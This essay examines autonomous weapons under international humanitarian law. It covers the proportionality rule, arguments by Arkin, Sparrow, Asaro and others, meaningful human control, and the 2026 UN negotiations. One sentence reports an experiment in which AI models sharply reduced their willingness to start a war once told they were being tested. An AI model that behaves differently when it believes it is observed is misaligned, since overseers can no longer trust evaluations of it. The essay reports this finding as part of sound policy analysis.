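International humanitarian law, the law that governs fighting, sets three main rules for any attack. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. Attackers also may not target soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, contains all three rules. The United States never ratified it but accepts that distinction and proportionality bind every state.

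Proportionality is the hardest of the three to automate. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stands in a courtyard beside a block of flats. At 9 a.m. a brigade starts crossing a river within its range. Staff estimate that bombing the launcher would kill about six residents, while its rockets could kill 40 soldiers on the bridge and halt the offensive. Many commanders would consider the six deaths terrible but not excessive. By 11 a.m. the brigade has crossed and moved out of range. A camera over the courtyard would show the same launcher and flats, but the strike would now bring little military advantage and would be hard to defend. If the brigade has to retreat across the bridge at noon, the advantage rises again.

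Software can help to estimate the six deaths. A programmer who wanted it to make the whole decision might write a rule that allows an attack when

$$H \le k\,A$$

where $H$ is the expected civilian harm, $A$ is the military advantage and $k$ is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Someone would have to keep updating $A$ as the battle changed, and the law gives no value for $k$. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing campaign of the previous year. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would be unlikely to give the two sides of the comparison the same weights, and suggested asking what a reasonable military commander would decide.

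Writing the formula therefore moves the judgement from the commander to the programmer. People sometimes make this judgement in advance too. In October 2023, Israeli forces reportedly received an order that accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for an ordinary fighter, a limit set before anyone had seen the target.

Precautions add options that a program scoring a single strike would miss. The staff might warn the residents, delay the crossing until the launcher leaves the courtyard, or use a smaller warhead that would probably kill two residents instead of six.

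None of this proves that the law requires a person to approve each shot. The Protocol imposes the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and according to the Pentagon's law of war manual, such rules bind people, not weapons. But the Protocol doesn't specify how long before the shot the person must decide. At 8.50 a.m. the commander could judge that destroying any launcher that fires at the bridge is worth the likely harm, and set a weapon to stop searching at 11.

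A commander can judge some facts before activating a weapon, but not others. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* that a combatant may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires. The commander can't know this in advance, so the weapon has to recognise it. The law makes a strong case for requiring a person to judge whether an attack is worth the harm it would cause, and a weaker case for requiring a person to fire every shot.

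### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that machines could eventually obey these rules better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that a robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself and feels no rage when a comrade dies. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property without need. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. Arkin also gave the Vincennes as an example of people distorting evidence to fit what they already believe, which he argued a machine need not do.

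His design adds a separate program, the ethical governor, which checks each proposed attack against prohibitions in the law and the rules of engagement before the weapon fires, and blocks the attack if any of them applies. The governor relies on sensor data, so if the sensors misidentify a farmer's rake as a rifle, it will not block the attack.

Arkin's argument therefore depends on machines recognising facts such as surrender at least as well as soldiers do. The published results described earlier, for the easier task of labelling vehicles and people, give little reason to think machines can do this yet. He limited his claim to narrow missions and has supported a moratorium until the technology is good enough, so the weak results are a stronger objection to using such machines now than to his prediction.

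His argument also assumes that obeying the law is most of what we want from a soldier. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, describes a counterexample in *Army of None*. In 2004, in the mountains of Afghanistan, his team saw a girl of five or six circling them with some goats, and realised she was reporting their position by radio. Scharre believes the law allowed them to shoot her as an enemy scout, but says nobody on the team raised the idea. A robot programmed to attack every lawful target might have fired. Its programmers could forbid attacks on children, but they would have to think of that case beforehand, along with all the others in which a decent soldier would hold fire.

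### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Even a machine that followed the law better than soldiers do would sometimes kill the wrong people. In his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible for those deaths. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it would make unpredictable choices, so it seems unfair to blame them for this one. The commander who sent the aircraft could not control its choice, so blaming the commander seems unfair too. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer.

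Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible. He also held that fighting justly requires someone to be answerable for each death, so he thought it wrong to use such a weapon at all.

His argument applies only if the weapon is unpredictable enough to excuse the commander but not so unpredictable that launching it is reckless. Perhaps few weapons meet both conditions. If tests show that an aircraft attacks surrendering soldiers once in 1,000 missions, a commander who launches it has chosen to take that risk and can be held responsible for that choice.

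Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016), reject Sparrow's other premise, that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death. A bridge can collapse even though its engineers met every sensible standard, and nobody concludes that building it was wrong. Simpson and Müller ask whether using a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly. They argue that a government should set the failure rate it will tolerate, much as it does for other dangerous products, and hold makers and users to it. Roughly, a weapon could be acceptable if it put civilians in no more danger than human soldiers would.

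Their defence is therefore a case for strict regulation, and it depends on whether regulators can measure the failure rate, which takes thousands of trials when failures are rare. The comparison with bridges is also incomplete, because people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while the residents of the flats gain nothing from a better way of attacking the launcher outside.

Human decisions often leave nobody to blame in practice, contrary to what Sparrow's defenders might still argue. International criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge for a war crime, so a careless mistake is usually not one. People made the decisions behind the Kabul drone strike and the downing of Iran Air 655. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the strike, and the United States agreed in a 1996 settlement to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the flight but did not admit liability. The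 UN mission on Iran thought that the failure at Minab went beyond negligence, yet no court has tried anyone for it.

Autonomous weapons could widen this gap, but keeping a person in the loop can also make that person a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An officer with 20 seconds to approve a target may take the blame for software and a schedule that other people chose.

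### Dignity and the right reasons

The philosopher Peter Asaro objects to autonomous killing even when someone would be held responsible for it. In a 2012 article, he argued that people may not give an automated process the authority to take a life, because a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a related argument in a 2013 report that urged states to suspend work on autonomous weapons. He thought that a machine without morality or mortality should not have power over human life. A machine only processes a target, so it cannot show mercy as a soldier might when he sees the person in front of him. Gisel likewise objects that these weapons turn people into data for an algorithm to analyse.

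Ordinary warfare also kills people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner who shells a map reference has not thought about the men there, and they can't appeal to his mercy. If dignity requires a person to think about each death, the 20-second reviews in Gaza violated it too. Asaro and Heyns could condemn such strikes as well, but their objection would then apply to careless killing in general, not only to killing by machines.

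They also need to show that the manner of a killing can matter more than the number of deaths, since the people killed in the 10 extra mistakes had dignity too. The idea has some plausibility, because many people would refuse to replace judges with software even if it convicted fewer innocent defendants. But a defendant gets a hearing, while usually neither a human nor a machine considers the individual case of a soldier in battle. The argument is most persuasive against weapons that target particular people or types of people, and it does not apply to guns that fire at incoming missiles.

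In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser focus on the judgement and reasons of whoever does the killing. They first claim that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules cannot reproduce it. They then argue that even a machine that always made the right choice would not make it for the right reasons. They compare such a machine to a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of an ethnicity he hates, but who attacks only legitimate targets. Most of us would see something wrong with sending him, although he kills the same people another soldier would have.

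The claim about rules is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2015, because developers now train models on examples instead of writing out every rule, and people also learn moral judgement partly from examples. But this training does not make the models good judges: in the experiment described earlier, telling them they were being tested cut their average willingness to start a war by almost two-thirds, though nothing about the war had changed.

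The claim about reasons depends on treating the machine as something that chooses. A heat-seeking missile has no reasons for following one aircraft and not another, and nobody objects, because the pilot who fired it had reasons. If an autonomous weapon is a more complicated version of that missile, its commander's reasons are what matter. Purves and colleagues reply that an autonomous weapon makes a decision of its own, which a missile doesn't. Even then, the comparison with the racist is imperfect, since he has terrible reasons and the machine has none. The absence of good reasons might well decide between two equally accurate attackers, but it seems a weak ground for accepting twice as many mistakes.

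### Meaningful human control

Many of these critics ask for meaningful human control, a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. In a 2018 paper, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it. They set two conditions, neither of which requires a person to trigger each attack. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for what it does.

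In 2003, for example, a Patriot battery shot down a returning British Tornado. The battery's crew wanted to stop missiles and spare friendly aircraft, but the software's criteria for a missile were so broad that they included the jet. The system failed the tracking condition because its classification did not respond to the fact the crew cared about most.

To apply the tracing condition, an investigator would look for someone who knew the software could make this mistake and took responsibility for using it. The crew don't meet this description, because the Army had trained them to trust the system and they had a poor picture of the air traffic overhead. An official who knew about the faulty identification equipment and deployed the battery anyway might meet it. If there was no such person, nobody had meaningful control of the weapon, even though the crew had a minute in which they could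 have held fire.

Testers could apply the first condition by flying a friendly aircraft along a missile's likely path and checking whether the classification changes. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots already stresses part of the second. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the UN talks in March, calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control. But the conditions do not specify how often a weapon must respond correctly, or which reasons are relevant when an army and its critics disagree, so two governments could accept both conditions and still reach opposite verdicts on the same weapon.

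The US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" focuses more on the person's decision than on how closely the weapon's behaviour follows it. An official relying on that phrase alone could have argued that the Patriot crew judged the target but got it wrong. Directive 3000.09, issued nine years later, also requires realistic testing and training in a weapon's limits, so a lawyer applying the whole document would find many of the same faults.

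A more important difference is who decides how much human involvement is enough. The word "appropriate" leaves that decision largely to the government that owns the weapon, while campaigners want a standard that outsiders can hold governments to. In March 2026 the American delegation at the UN talks reportedly objected to the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead.

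### The September 2026 text

The experts' text of September 2026 uses both words. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented it to diplomats a week later. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, he said the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. It also covers reducing risks over a weapon's lifetime and responsibility for its use. He said users must be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects, which is close to part of the tracing condition.

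Before the group adopted the text, in den Bosch also recorded the group's understanding of the definition. According to another United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It treats weapons differently if they attack a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, such as one formation they have identified. A swarm that a brigade sends against a particular column of tanks would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, while one sent to find any tanks in a valley would seem to fall inside it. The hard case from earlier, in which the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, would then also fall outside the definition and be less regulated.

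The earlier draft went into more detail about control. Bonnie Docherty listed the contents of its paragraph 36 in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September. Under that paragraph, a responsible chain of command would oversee each weapon, only a person could change its targets or mission, and someone would have to be able to deactivate it. The paragraph also mentioned limits on area, time, type of target and number of attacks.

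Some of the draft was left out of the result. France's delegate said the missing elements included limits on a system's power to change its own mission and legal reviews of modified weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others also secured the removal of references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Without a reference to traceability, the text is harder to read as requiring anything like the philosophers' second condition.

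States also disagree about the legal effect of the surviving words. Just before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard, and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct control of a weapon. It also said that "must" in the text only restates duties states already have. If other governments read the text this way, a state could endorse every paragraph without changing any of its weapons.

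### What governments want

The ICRC wants further-reaching rules than the other main participants. Its working paper (ICRC, 2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank meets that definition, but a bridge becomes a military objective only because of where it is or how an army uses it, and judging that takes the kind of context that changed between 9 and 11 a.m. in the example. The restriction would therefore keep autonomous weapons away from many of the targets that need the most judgement. It would not settle proportionality, because it would still allow them to target the rocket launcher beside the flats, which is military by nature.

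The United States says existing law governs these weapons and wants experts to work out in more detail how it applies. In September, its delegate asked for several more years for this work, with separate groups for legal and technical questions, and suggested that states voluntarily describe how they carry out their duties. The United States has opposed a binding treaty.

Russia goes further and sees no convincing argument for any new restriction. Its delegate said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, which is close to Arkin's view. He agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its own form of control, which would let a government certify its own compliance.

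China's position is harder to classify. It told the September meeting that it supports developing rules for new technologies within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition included features such as being impossible to stop once started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China would give up little under the ban.

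The states that want a treaty were disappointed by the September text but willing to build on it. Austria complained that a few delegations had changed it at the last minute, and said another round of discussion would settle nothing. Switzerland wants binding rules but would accept combining them with political commitments. Panama suggested that the experts meet for no more than five days if they were only going to repeat themselves. India, which supports neither side fully, wanted the review conference to endorse the text and give the experts more time, and warned against stigmatising the technology.

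### Two more years

In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states supporting binding rules. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents of a binding result.

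Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports the conference's Swiss president as saying that some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate", so the conference compromised on "develop". The experts now have two years to produce an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Their previous mandate, quoted in a United Nations (2025) document, asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument". The new mandate is therefore a real step forward, though the experts could still recommend a non-binding declaration at the end of the two years.

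Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding agreement was still possible. Anews reports that the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution, supported by 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, that called for negotiating an instrument. States that lose patience could negotiate through the General Assembly, where no single member has a veto, or among themselves. India, South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums, and Russia said that doing so would be counterproductive.

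States have negotiated a weapons ban outside the convention before. After its members failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996, a group led by Canada negotiated one separately within about a year. More than 160 countries joined, and some armies outside the ban also used mines less. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the ban, citing the threat from Russia.
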